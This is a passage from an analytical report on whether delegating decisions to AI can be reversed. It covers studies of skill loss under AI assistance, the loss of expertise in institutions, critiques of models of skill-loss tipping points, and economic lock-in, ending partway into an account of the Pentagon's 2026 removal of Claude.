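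Adults learning on the job show a similar effect. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, and afterwards they scored 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. InfoQ (2026) gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. That gap is the most worrying one for a principal who hopes to supervise a delegate or take over from it. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been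 coding for at least seven years.

Results varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| What the programmer asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
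| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so perhaps those who were already better learners asked better questions. The results for the tutoring version of GPT-4 are stronger evidence that the design of the help matters, because Bastani and colleagues assigned that version at random.

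Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. They gave people fraction problems, let some participants use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. How the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated that gap, so they ran a larger experiment with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the control group. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so some of the gap may reflect lower effort after the AI was removed.

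All three teams tested people straight after the AI session, and none retested them after a week or a month of unaided work. The experiments therefore show that delegation can displace learning, but they provide little evidence of how long learners would need to catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect worse results from AI agents that do the whole job, since even the least attentive participants in their study had to type requests.

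### Losing the experts: Britain's Astute submarines

An institution can lose a skill when the people who have it leave, even if they all remain good at it. The best-documented case is Britain's Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines, which John Schank and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined in *Learning from Experience*, volume III (2011).

The Ministry of Defence used to employ the engineers who led the design of the Navy's submarines. For the Astute class it passed that responsibility to industry, expecting a private company to do the work more cheaply and to carry the risk. In 1997 it signed a contract for three boats with GEC-Marconi, an electronics and defence company that had recently bought the shipyard at Barrow but had never designed a submarine. The ministry reduced its own technical staff and involved itself less in the work.

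The shipyard had been losing people too. Britain had left a long gap between designing its previous class of submarines and starting on the Astute, and the workforce at Barrow had fallen from roughly 13,000 to about 3,000. The remaining designers had to learn new three-dimensional design software on the job. The work fell years behind, and the ministry no longer had enough engineers assigned to it to see how bad the problems were. In 2003 the ministry agreed to put in about £430 million more, while BAE Systems, which had since bought the business, contributed £250 million.

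Neither side had enough people who knew how to design a submarine, so money alone couldn't solve the problem. They turned to Electric Boat, an American company that had just used similar software to design a submarine for the US Navy. Electric Boat sent experienced staff to Barrow, and one of its managers took charge of the project there. The Navy commissioned the first boat in 2010. By then the National Audit Office had reported that the programme was 57 months behind schedule and 53% over budget.

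Delegation explains only part of this. Whoever was in charge, the shipyard would have lost its designers because of the gap in orders, and the new software would have caused trouble. By delegating, the ministry lost the ability to notice that its contractor was failing and to do something about it. Schank and colleagues conclude that the ministry should have kept enough expertise to be an informed customer. That role takes far fewer people than designing a submarine, but those people still need to have worked on one.

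American help rescued the delegate but did not return the decision to the principal, since industry carried on designing the submarines. Britain could get that help because a close ally had kept building submarines and was willing to share some of its most closely guarded technology. A principal should not count on such a rescue unless it has checked who would help and what they would want in return.

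### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Britain couldn't have recovered its expertise from the old drawings alone. Much of what engineers know is tacit. They can use it but can't fully put it into words, and others learn it by working beside them. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers from American weapons laboratories, who said that calculations could not settle whether a bomb would work and that the necessary judgment came from years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the inventing.

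They support this with the history of how the bomb spread. British scientists had worked on the first American bombs and the Soviet Union had spies in the project, yet Britain needed more than five years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test, and the Soviet Union needed four years after the war. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had taken just over two years. The comparison is imperfect because the later programmes also had to build reactors and factories to make plutonium, which takes years however well people understand the design. Even so, the history is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country can preserve an ability through written records alone.

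Recovering a lost skill can be slow and expensive, as happened with an American warhead material code-named Fogbank. The government stopped making it around 1989 because it had enough, not because it had delegated production. In 2000 the agency that maintains the warheads decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish old ones. According to *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The resulting problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warheads by at least a year.

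The records would not have been enough anyway. Los Alamos explained in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) that engineers reconstructed the old process and followed it, but the material sometimes came out wrong. The original raw material contained an impurity that the product needed, and modern suppliers removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s never knew the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

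The US Navy's return to navigating by the stars was far easier. From the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy cut back its teaching of celestial navigation because ships had satellite positioning. It resumed in 2015, partly out of worry that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. Tim Prudente reported in the Capital Gazette's *Seeing Stars, Again* (2015) that the first students to take the new course got about three hours of it, and that the Navy drew on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. The standard was low, since three hours is enough to explain the theory but not to train a navigator. Still, the Navy had advantages that the Fogbank engineers lacked: textbooks cover celestial navigation in full, other people still taught it, and a student can check a result against a satellite reading a minute later.

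### The work that trains successors

People acquire tacit knowledge by doing junior work, which is often the first work a principal delegates. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane studied trainee surgeons at American teaching hospitals. In conventional surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so the trainee takes part from the beginning. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon do nearly everything alone while the trainee watches. Beane found that only a minority of trainees became good at robotic surgery, often by getting around the official training, for instance by specialising early or operating with little supervision. Patients had experienced surgeons throughout, so a hospital that looked only at its results would not have noticed that most trainees were failing to learn the skill.

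Something similar may be happening to young office workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have been tracking American employment by age and by how much of each job AI can do. In *No Widespread Displacement*, their August 2026 update, they find no general loss of jobs, but they put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. If the decline lasts, firms will still have their experienced staff for years but fewer people to replace them.

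Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are ones people can do from home, and beginners are harder to teach at a distance, so firms may have become less keen to hire them. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), studied software engineers at a large American company. Before the pandemic, engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team got 22% more written feedback on their code than those who didn't, and most of that advantage vanished when the offices closed. The Stanford economists tested the idea in the first version of their study, in 2025, and still found a decline among young workers when they left out jobs that suit remote work. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, though it could easily be part of it.

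The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is distance, a firm can bring its juniors and their teachers back into the same room. If AI has taken over the work, juniors will have nothing to practise on even in the same room, so the firm will have to set real work aside for them, although AI could do it more cheaply.

### What to measure

To find out whether the skill survives, an assessor should first measure how well people handle real cases without the delegate. Asking people to rate themselves is no substitute, because they can misjudge their own performance. In the Turkish trial, pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did worse than the control group but didn't think they had, and those who used the tutor wrongly believed they had done better.

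How well someone performs with the delegate's help doesn't reliably show how well they would perform alone, either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of an AI-era style improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards that style was associated with better performance without AI. The paper's explanation is that some people use AI to learn more while others use it to avoid learning, and that qualifying for the contests separates the two groups. The study is observational, so other differences between the groups could explain the results, but it illustrates why two people with equally good AI-assisted work may differ greatly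 in what they can do alone.

Most organisations have little of this information. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI use show far more about how people apply existing skills than about whether they are learning new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. A principal can partly fill the gap for its own staff by having them decide some cases alone, though this may take many cases. By the standard formula, an assessor would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A hospital might manage that, but an individual doctor usually couldn't tell from her own results that she was getting worse.

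The number of recent practitioners is easier to establish. It should include only people who have made the decision without the delegate within the period the skill is known to last. Job titles are a poor guide, because a loan officer who has spent three years approving an algorithm's recommendations is still called a loan officer.

If there are too few such people, restoration time depends on how long it takes to train one and how many trainers are available. Suppose a bank needs 40 loan officers. Training takes six months, each trainer can train two people at a time while doing her own job, and new officers need a year's experience before they can train others. The table shows how long it takes the bank to have at least 40 officers, assuming it can't hire experienced people elsewhere.

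| Officers still able to train others | Time to reach 40 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 12 months |
| 4 | 24 months |
| 2 | 30 months |
| 0 | Never, without outside help |

The time to train one person is the same in every row, so a bank that knew only that figure might think it could resume making lending decisions itself in six months. It also has to check whether its remaining trainers will still be there when it needs them. If the last two are both 63 and plan to retire at 65, the bank has two years before it drops to the bottom row, and it won't be able to see this coming from its lending results.

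## Models in which skill loss reaches a tipping point

People who delegate a task practise it less, so they get worse at it, which gives them more reason to delegate. Two preprints from 2026 model this loop with equations, and both find a point beyond which it drives skill down towards zero. An assessor would want to know how close a principal is to that point, and whether a principal who has passed it can still take the decision back. The equations give more reason to think such a recovery is possible than some of the accompanying text does.

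### Practice, decay and reliance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, imagine a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks, does some of them alone and gives the rest to an AI. Her skill *s* and the AI's skill *a* both lie between 0 and 1, and *p* is the share of tasks she delegates. A teacher or other outsider marks all the work, and the penalty for errors is the square of the distance from perfect skill. Her skill changes at the rate

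d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*].

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which is faster the more tasks she does unaided and the more she still has to learn. The second is decay, which is faster the more she delegates and the more skill she has to lose. Δ sets the strength of decay relative to learning, and the factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1. The share she delegates changes at the rate

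d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

She delegates more whenever her own errors cost more than the AI's, and less whenever they cost less. κ sets how quickly she adjusts.

The tipping point appears only when people adjust how much they delegate in response to the results they see. If a manager instead delegated a fixed share *p* of her work, her skill would settle at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*) wherever it started. With Δ = 2, that is 0.67 if she delegates a fifth of the work and 0.33 if she delegates half.

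When they do, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the person reaches full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. Between them lies a balance point, which mathematicians call a saddle, where her skill equals the AI's and learning exactly offsets decay. The delegated share there is

*p* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + Δ*a*).

Almost nobody stays at the balance point, because a small deviation in either direction grows. A boundary curve through this point separates starting positions that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the curve never slopes downwards as skill increases, so a beginner can't safely delegate as much as an expert.

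Suppose two people have skill 0.4 and use an AI with skill 0.5. One starts by delegating 20% of her tasks and the other 30% of his. Δ is 2 and κ is 3, the paper's default values. Solving the equations numerically shows that both improve at first and delegate more, because the AI is still better than they are. The first overtakes the AI after about two units of time, when she is delegating roughly a quarter of her work, and then relies on it less and less. The second reaches a skill of about 0.43 and then starts to decline, because by then he is delegating too much to keep improving. For people who start at skill 0.4, the boundary between these two outcomes is an initial share of about 24%.

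### Why a better AI makes the bad outcome more likely

If the same two people use an AI with skill 0.8, the balance point moves to a share of 11%. The boundary doesn't slope downwards, so it is at most 11% for anyone less skilled than the AI. Both people are now on the wrong side of it, although neither has changed anything.

| AI skill | Share delegated at the balance point (Δ = 2) | Time an unaided person needs to get from skill 0.4 to the AI's level |
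|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10.9 |

A person's reliance on the AI keeps growing until her skill exceeds the AI's, which takes longer when the AI is better. She also learns more slowly as she approaches perfection, so less delegation is enough to cancel her progress.

The last column also matters to a principal who judges the delegation by its results. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse with it than she would have without it, even counting the AI's share of the work. This happens no later than the point at which she would have matched the AI by practising alone. With an AI of skill 0.5, any advantage ends within 0.7 time units, but with an AI of skill 0.9 it can last up to 10.9. The principal may therefore see good results for longest when the risk to skill is greatest.

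The model also produces hysteresis. If a firm uses the better AI for long enough, its staff will delegate most of their work and lose much of their skill. Going back to the weaker AI won't reverse this, because they are now past the weaker AI's boundary too.

Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations of their model, some by algebra and some only by simulation, and kept finding two outcomes separated by a boundary. If people overestimate the AI, more of them end up with low skill. If they learn something from reading its output, their skill stops falling at a level above zero. For example, if the AI's output teaches them half as strongly as they forget, their skill under full delegation settles at a third of the AI's skill level.

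However, the boundary depends on the assumption that a person can always overtake the AI eventually. In the model, anyone who practises alone approaches perfect skill, while the AI always falls short of it. That assumption is false for tasks where the AI already beats the best people. If the AI's skill is set to 1 (perfect skill), the boundary disappears and everyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything.

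### Recovery when someone stops the delegation

In an earlier abstract for *The Geometry of Learning under AI Delegation* (2026), Huang and Vishnoi described early decisions as "effectively irreversible under the induced dynamics", a phrase they later dropped. The qualifier "under the induced dynamics" is essential because it assumes that a person chooses for herself how much to delegate. When a principal undoes a delegation, it makes that choice for her.

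Suppose the principal revokes the delegation, so that *p* is zero and stays there. The decay term disappears and skill grows at the rate *s*(1 − *s*)², which is positive for any skill between 0 and 1. Skill therefore always comes back. The time it takes to get from skill *s* to 0.8 is *F*(0.8) − *F*(*s*), where

*F*(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + 1/(1 − *s*).

*F*(0.8) is 6.39 and *F*(0.4) is 1.26, so recovery from 0.4 takes 5.1 time units. The table compares this with the time it takes to lose the skill if the person delegates everything and Δ is 2.

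| Skill after the loss | Time to fall there from 0.8 | Time to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 10.0 |

Moderate losses of skill take longer to repair than to occur, so a principal that notices a decline can't count on reversing it quickly. But even someone who has lost nearly all of a skill needs only about twice as long to recover as someone who has lost half.

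Self-correction therefore stops at the boundary. Past it, people who respond to their results in the ordinary way move further from doing the work themselves instead of drifting back to it, and someone has to intervene. The change would be irreversible only if intervention also failed, and nothing in this model makes it fail.

An intervention that ends too early can fail, though. Suppose a person's skill is 0.01, the AI's is 0.8, and her manager cuts the delegated share to 1% and then lets her decide again. With κ = 3, she is delegating half her work again in less than two time units, but she needs ten to recover. The manager has to keep delegation at or very near zero until her skill is high enough to put her on the right side of the boundary when she can use the AI freely again.

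The boundary also differs from the capability threshold, which depends on how long the principal can wait. If the tolerable interruption is six time units and the required skill is 0.8, a person with skill 0.4 who delegates most of her work is on the wrong side of the boundary but can still recover in time. A beginner with skill 0.1 who delegates almost nothing may be on the right side of the boundary but would need 7.5 time units to reach the required skill, which is longer than the tolerable interruption.

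Both recovery times assume that the person is still there to relearn the skill and that somebody can still assess her work. An organisation that has lost its experienced staff may meet neither condition, and the model leaves out retirement, dismissal and the training of successors. Its conclusion that skill always returns applies to individuals with a competent teacher.

### A claimed critical level of AI capability

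Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a whole population instead of one person, and their conclusions are much more alarming. *H* is human capability as a fraction of full competence, *D* is the share of tasks people delegate, and *K* is the capability of the AI. Capability changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

As before, people learn from the tasks they do themselves and forget in proportion to what they delegate. α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The small number ε, which they set at 0.01, allows people to start learning from nothing. Delegation changes at the rate

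d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

People delegate more if the AI is more capable than they are, and also if others are delegating, which the model measures with *D̄*, the average share delegated across the population. γ and δ set the strength of these two motives. The peer pressure is new, and it means that people can keep delegating more even after they have become slightly better than the AI.

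This model also has two stable states, one with full capability and no delegation and the other with no capability and full delegation. To find the tipping point, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, repeated this 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI capability (*K*), and recorded average human capability over the last 20 steps. Human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They define the critical threshold as the value of *K* where the fall is steepest, about 0.85. Changing the other parameters moved the threshold within a range of roughly 0.82 to 0.92, although they ran those checks with different baseline values.

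The equations have no critical point at 0.85. The state of full capability remains stable for every *K* below 1, and Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary. A simpler explanation for at least part of the collapse is that the boundary moves as *K* rises and eventually passes the population's starting position, after which the population moves toward the other outcome. In every run, people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. In the supplement, a population that starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates 2% stays near full capability at every *K* below 1, which supports this explanation. The 0.85 threshold therefore applies to one starting population, and a profession that starts from a different position will have a different threshold or none.

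Park and colleagues nevertheless use the figure to classify real AI systems. They divide a system's scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts, cap each ratio at 1 and take the average. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, which would mean that AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago. GPT-4's bar exam result is disputed, and a lower estimate brings its average down to 0.83, below the threshold. A more basic problem is that people in the model compare *K* with *H*, so the two must be on the same scale, and nobody has shown that a ratio of exam scores is on the same scale as a doctor's or a programmer's remaining competence.

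### Testing the claim that recovery takes centuries

Park and colleagues say that recovery from near-zero capability takes about 1/(αε), which is 100/α when ε is 0.01. Their equation does not imply their conclusion that a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to recover.

With delegation held at zero, the capability equation becomes d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*). Integrating it from a capability of zero gives the time needed to reach *H*:

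*T* = [ln((*H* + ε)/(1 − *H*)) + ln(1/ε)] / [α(1 + ε)].

For *H* = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 1.40 + 4.61, so *T* is about 6/α, roughly a seventeenth of the claimed 100/α. The claimed figure would be right if people kept learning as slowly as they do when starting from nothing. In the equation they learn faster as they become more capable, so ε affects *T* only through its logarithm, and making ε ten times smaller adds only 2.3/α to *T*.

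The paper gives conflicting figures for the time it takes to return to half of full capability. With α = 0.05, the supplement gives about 2,000 units, but the integral gives 92. The main text gives 77.8 for the same ε, which is very close to the equation's result for a starting value of 0.01 instead of zero.

With the baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, a population that delegates everything takes 146 units of time to fall from a capability of 0.8 to 0.01, and 105 units to climb back once it stops delegating. If the fall took a decade, the recovery would take about seven years rather than centuries, but that is still a very long interruption for a hospital or an air force.

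The loss is truly irreversible only when ε and capability are both exactly zero, because learning then has nothing to build on. This can happen to an organisation, as with the bank that had no loan officers left to train others, and it then has to bring in the skill from outside. Even with ε at zero, a population that retains 1% of its capability gets back to 0.8 in a time of about 6/α.

The value of α that Park and colleagues obtain from school test scores, 0.013, doesn't support the longer estimate, because it can't be a measure of how fast people learn. If the unit of time is a year, as the data suggest, this value makes 6/α about 460 years. But by the same equation, pupils who started with no mathematics and delegated none of it would need almost 400 years to reach the level of the average 15-year-old in 2003. Actual pupils had reached it by the age of 15.

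### How well the data support the model

Park and colleagues fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test that the OECD gives to 15-year-olds every few years. The scores came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the share of people with internet access as the measure of delegation. With three parameters, the equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores.

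This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation is probably between countries whose scores are consistently high or low, and any model that starts each country at the right score will reproduce it. A separate straight line for each country fits better, at 98.1%. Park and colleagues prefer their equation because it uses fewer parameters, and it has the best score on BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters (521 against 541 for the straight lines, where lower is better). But the equation also needs a starting score for each of the 15 countries, which can't be derived from its three shared parameters. If those starting scores come from the data and each counts as a parameter, the equation's BIC rises by 69 points to 590, which is worse than both alternatives.

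Internet access is also a poor proxy for delegation, because a pupil with a phone may use it to cheat at homework, to watch lessons on fractions or to do neither. The average score across OECD countries fell by 28 points over the period, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge the pandemic and other possible causes, and say that the data can't establish causation. PISA also tests different pupils each time, so a fall in the average doesn't show that any pupil lost a skill.

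Park and colleagues took internet access as given and left out the second equation, in which falling capability leads to more delegation. Without that equation, the model has no feedback loop and no threshold, so even a perfect fit would not have been evidence for a tipping point.

They estimated the speed of forgetting separately from each of four earlier findings. Each finding included only one measured decline, and they concede that choosing one parameter can always fit one number exactly.

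| Source of the estimate | Decline they assume | Over | Speed of forgetting, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils using a chatbot | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Polish doctors using AI in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Drivers using satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Airline pilots using autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The pupils scored lower than a control group that had practised without the chatbot, so they had probably learned less rather than forgotten more. The figure for drivers is based on a correlation of −0.68 between use of satellite navigation and spatial memory, which can't be used to measure the size of a decline. Park and colleagues say the speeds differ by a factor of about 25, but they get this by dividing a rate per session by a rate per month.

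The paper treats the 38% of pilots who failed a test as a 38% loss of capability. But a small loss of skill can make many pilots fail if most of them were only a little above the pass mark. Suppose the standard deviation of pilots' skill is 5% of the average, and 1% of pilots used to fail. If every pilot then lost skill equal to 10% of the average, about 37% would fail.

None of these estimates determines the threshold of 0.85, because the simulations use a β of 0.03 and a learning speed that Park and colleagues chose themselves. They write that the evidence bears on the speed of skill loss and not on the existence of a threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

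The same caution applies to their most quotable result, that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability. At *K* = 0.9, average capability in the simulation was 0.305 with this rule and 0.159 without it. The gain is large in relative terms, but the population still falls from 0.8 to less than a third of full capability. Only the strictest rule they tried, 40% unaided practice, kept average capability above 0.5. These results also assume that AI can take over only 70% of tasks, a limit that doesn't appear in the printed equations. Without that limit, a population that practised one day in five and delegated everything on the other four would eventually fall below 1% of full capability at the baseline speeds. Regular practice may well be a good policy, but we can't use this simulation to determine how much is enough.

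### Measurements that would make such models useful

An assessor shouldn't draw conclusions about a particular principal by comparing an AI's benchmark score with 0.85 or any other published threshold. The models are more useful for deciding what to watch. If staff delegate a growing share of their work while their unaided performance falls, delegation and skill loss are probably reinforcing each other, even if overall results are good. Replacing the AI with a better one is a reason to check again, even if the rules for using it haven't changed.

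Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their parameters from a record of repeated tasks. For each period, the assessor needs the share of tasks people delegated, their error rate on tasks they did alone and the AI's error rate on the same kind of task. The changes from one period to the next give Δ and κ. The tasks people do alone must be chosen at random, because people who choose for themselves may keep the easy ones and look more skilled than they are.

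They illustrate the method with invented data on a person who completes 50 tasks in each of four periods. Her delegated share rises from 20% to 38% while her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the AI's skill is 0.8. The estimates are 2.38 for Δ and 4.59 for κ, which puts the balance point at a share of 9.6%, so she was on the wrong side of the boundary from the start. Real data would be much noisier. If the tasks were marked only right or wrong, the 40 she did alone in the first period would give an estimate of her skill with a standard error of about 0.075, which is much larger than the 0.02 change to be detected by the second period. An assessor would need many more tasks per period or data from a group of similar people.

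The theory would be less plausible if people's early reliance on AI had no effect on their later skill, after controlling for their initial skill, or if a better AI did not lower the level of delegation at which skill starts to decline. A firm that introduces an AI system to some teams before others could test for both effects.

The most valuable measurement for judging whether a delegation is reversible would come from having someone stop delegating for long enough to relearn the task, and testing them several times along the way. Neither preprint uses such a measurement. Two tests would show only that the person had improved, but four or five would show whether they learn slowly at first and then faster, as both models predict for people who have lost almost all their skill, and roughly when they would reach the required standard. Until someone does this, nobody can convert the recovery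 times in either model into weeks.

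## What has come to depend on the delegate

Even if the restaurant owner had kept up her ordering and could still judge a crate of sea bass as well as anyone, dismissing the buyer would disrupt the restaurant. The chef writes the menu from a spreadsheet that the buyer sends at four o'clock, the bookkeeper pays invoices using codes he made up, and two suppliers deliver on credit because they know him. Nobody planned to make the restaurant depend on the buyer, but each of these people fitted their own work to his.

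### How competition turns into dependence

The economist Oliver Williamson described this process in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Before a customer signs a contract, several suppliers may compete for it, and the second-best bid is often nearly as good as the best. Once the contract is running, both sides invest in things that would be worth less outside the relationship, a property Williamson called asset specificity. A supplier might build a factory next door to its customer or buy a machine that makes only that customer's parts, and people on both sides learn how the other works. When the contract comes up for renewal, outsiders can't compete on equal terms because they would have to make these investments from scratch. Williamson called this change from open competition to mutual dependence the "fundamental transformation".

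When the contract is for making decisions, the investments include software that sends the delegate data in the right format, certificates that let only this delegate handle sensitive records, contracts with third parties, and staff habits. Most of these investments are small individually, and people who have never seen the contract make many of them, so the principal may not know how large the total is.

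In an invented example, two vendors offer a bank equally good lending software for £100,000 a year. The bank picks one and spends £300,000 connecting it to its records, training staff and getting it approved. Moving to the rival would cost another £300,000, or £60,000 a year, ignoring interest, if the bank expects to need such software for five more years. The vendor can therefore raise its price to almost £160,000 a year before the bank would gain by leaving.

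The vendor may be in a similar position if it has hired people who know only this bank's systems, which gives the bank some bargaining power. Williamson expected firms to anticipate the problem and protect themselves, for instance with long contracts. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Paul Joskow's study of American coal contracts, supports this. Power stations built beside a mine, for which buying coal elsewhere would be expensive, had much longer contracts than other power stations. But a long contract solves the pricing problem by making the delegation harder to revoke, which is a drawback for a principal who may want the decision back.

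### Increasing returns

Dependence can also grow because other people have made the same choice. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Brian Arthur imagined customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers improve it or more people know how to repair it.

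Suppose customers are choosing between two technologies, A and B. A customer's own preference is worth 5 points to her, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once A is more than five customers ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. On average, one technology captures the market after 36 customers. Each starts with an even chance of doing so, but if the first three customers all prefer A, its chance rises to 75%. If adoption added nothing to a technology's value, both would keep about half the market.

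Arthur showed that a technology that starts out ahead can attract everyone, even if its rival would have become better with the same number of users. Something similar can happen inside one organisation. After a hospital has connected its AI supplier to the records system for radiology, it can add cardiology cheaply, and by the tenth department it no longer asks other suppliers for bids.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the best-known example, the keyboard layout that most English-speaking typists use. David argued that it survived because typists' training has to match the machines, because each layout gets cheaper to use as more people learn it, and because retraining a typist is expensive. He thought better layouts existed, and cited US Navy tests in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout made up the cost of retraining within ten days.

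### Lock-in or satisfaction

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. A later government trial found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. So QWERTY may have lasted because it is good enough, and a delegate may last for the same reason. A restaurant owner may have kept her buyer for six years because she is happy with him.

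*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones. The examples in the table are invented.

| Degree | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice still has effects, but no alternative would have been better | A bank chose one of two equally good vendors by tossing a coin |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known, and changing now would cost more than it gains | The other vendor's software later became much better, but moving would cost more than the improvement is worth |
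| Third | People could have known about a better arrangement and reached it, but did not | The bank knew the other software was better and could have moved at a profit, but stayed |

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as an economic failure, and they think it is rare because anyone who spots a better arrangement can make money by helping people move to it, as a keyboard maker could by offering free retraining. This is a good argument about markets where someone can collect the profit, but it is weaker for a ministry, where the official who proposes a change takes the blame if it fails and keeps none of the savings. Second-degree path dependence is also enough to put a principal beyond the cost threshold, since a delegation can become too expensive to undo without anyone having made a mistake.

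To tell lock-in from satisfaction, an assessor can compare people who have a history with the delegate to people who don't. Benjamin Handel made this comparison for health insurance in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013). After prices changed at a large American firm, new employees chose plans that suited the new prices, while existing employees mostly kept the plans they had. Some existing employees would now have been better off with another plan whatever happened to their health, but most of them still didn't switch. Handel estimated that inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year. If an organisation's newest departments choose the same delegate as its oldest, satisfaction is the more likely reason the oldest have kept it.

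A forced break provides another test. When a strike closed part of the London Underground for two days in 2014, many commuters had to find another route. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017) that about 5% of them never went back to their old one. Those commuters had been using a worse route out of habit, whereas the other 95% either had a good route already or learned nothing useful from the strike. Principals seldom get this kind of evidence, because they rarely remove a delegate that still works.

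### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense did that in 2026. It had been using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. As late as March 2026, no other company's AI models were running on its classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The department mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports. Claude also worked inside Maven, a Palantir-run platform that analysts use to organise intelligence and identify potential targets.

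The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military up to six months to switch to another supplier. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the military had to replace Claude during a war.

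| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth order the removal | 0 |
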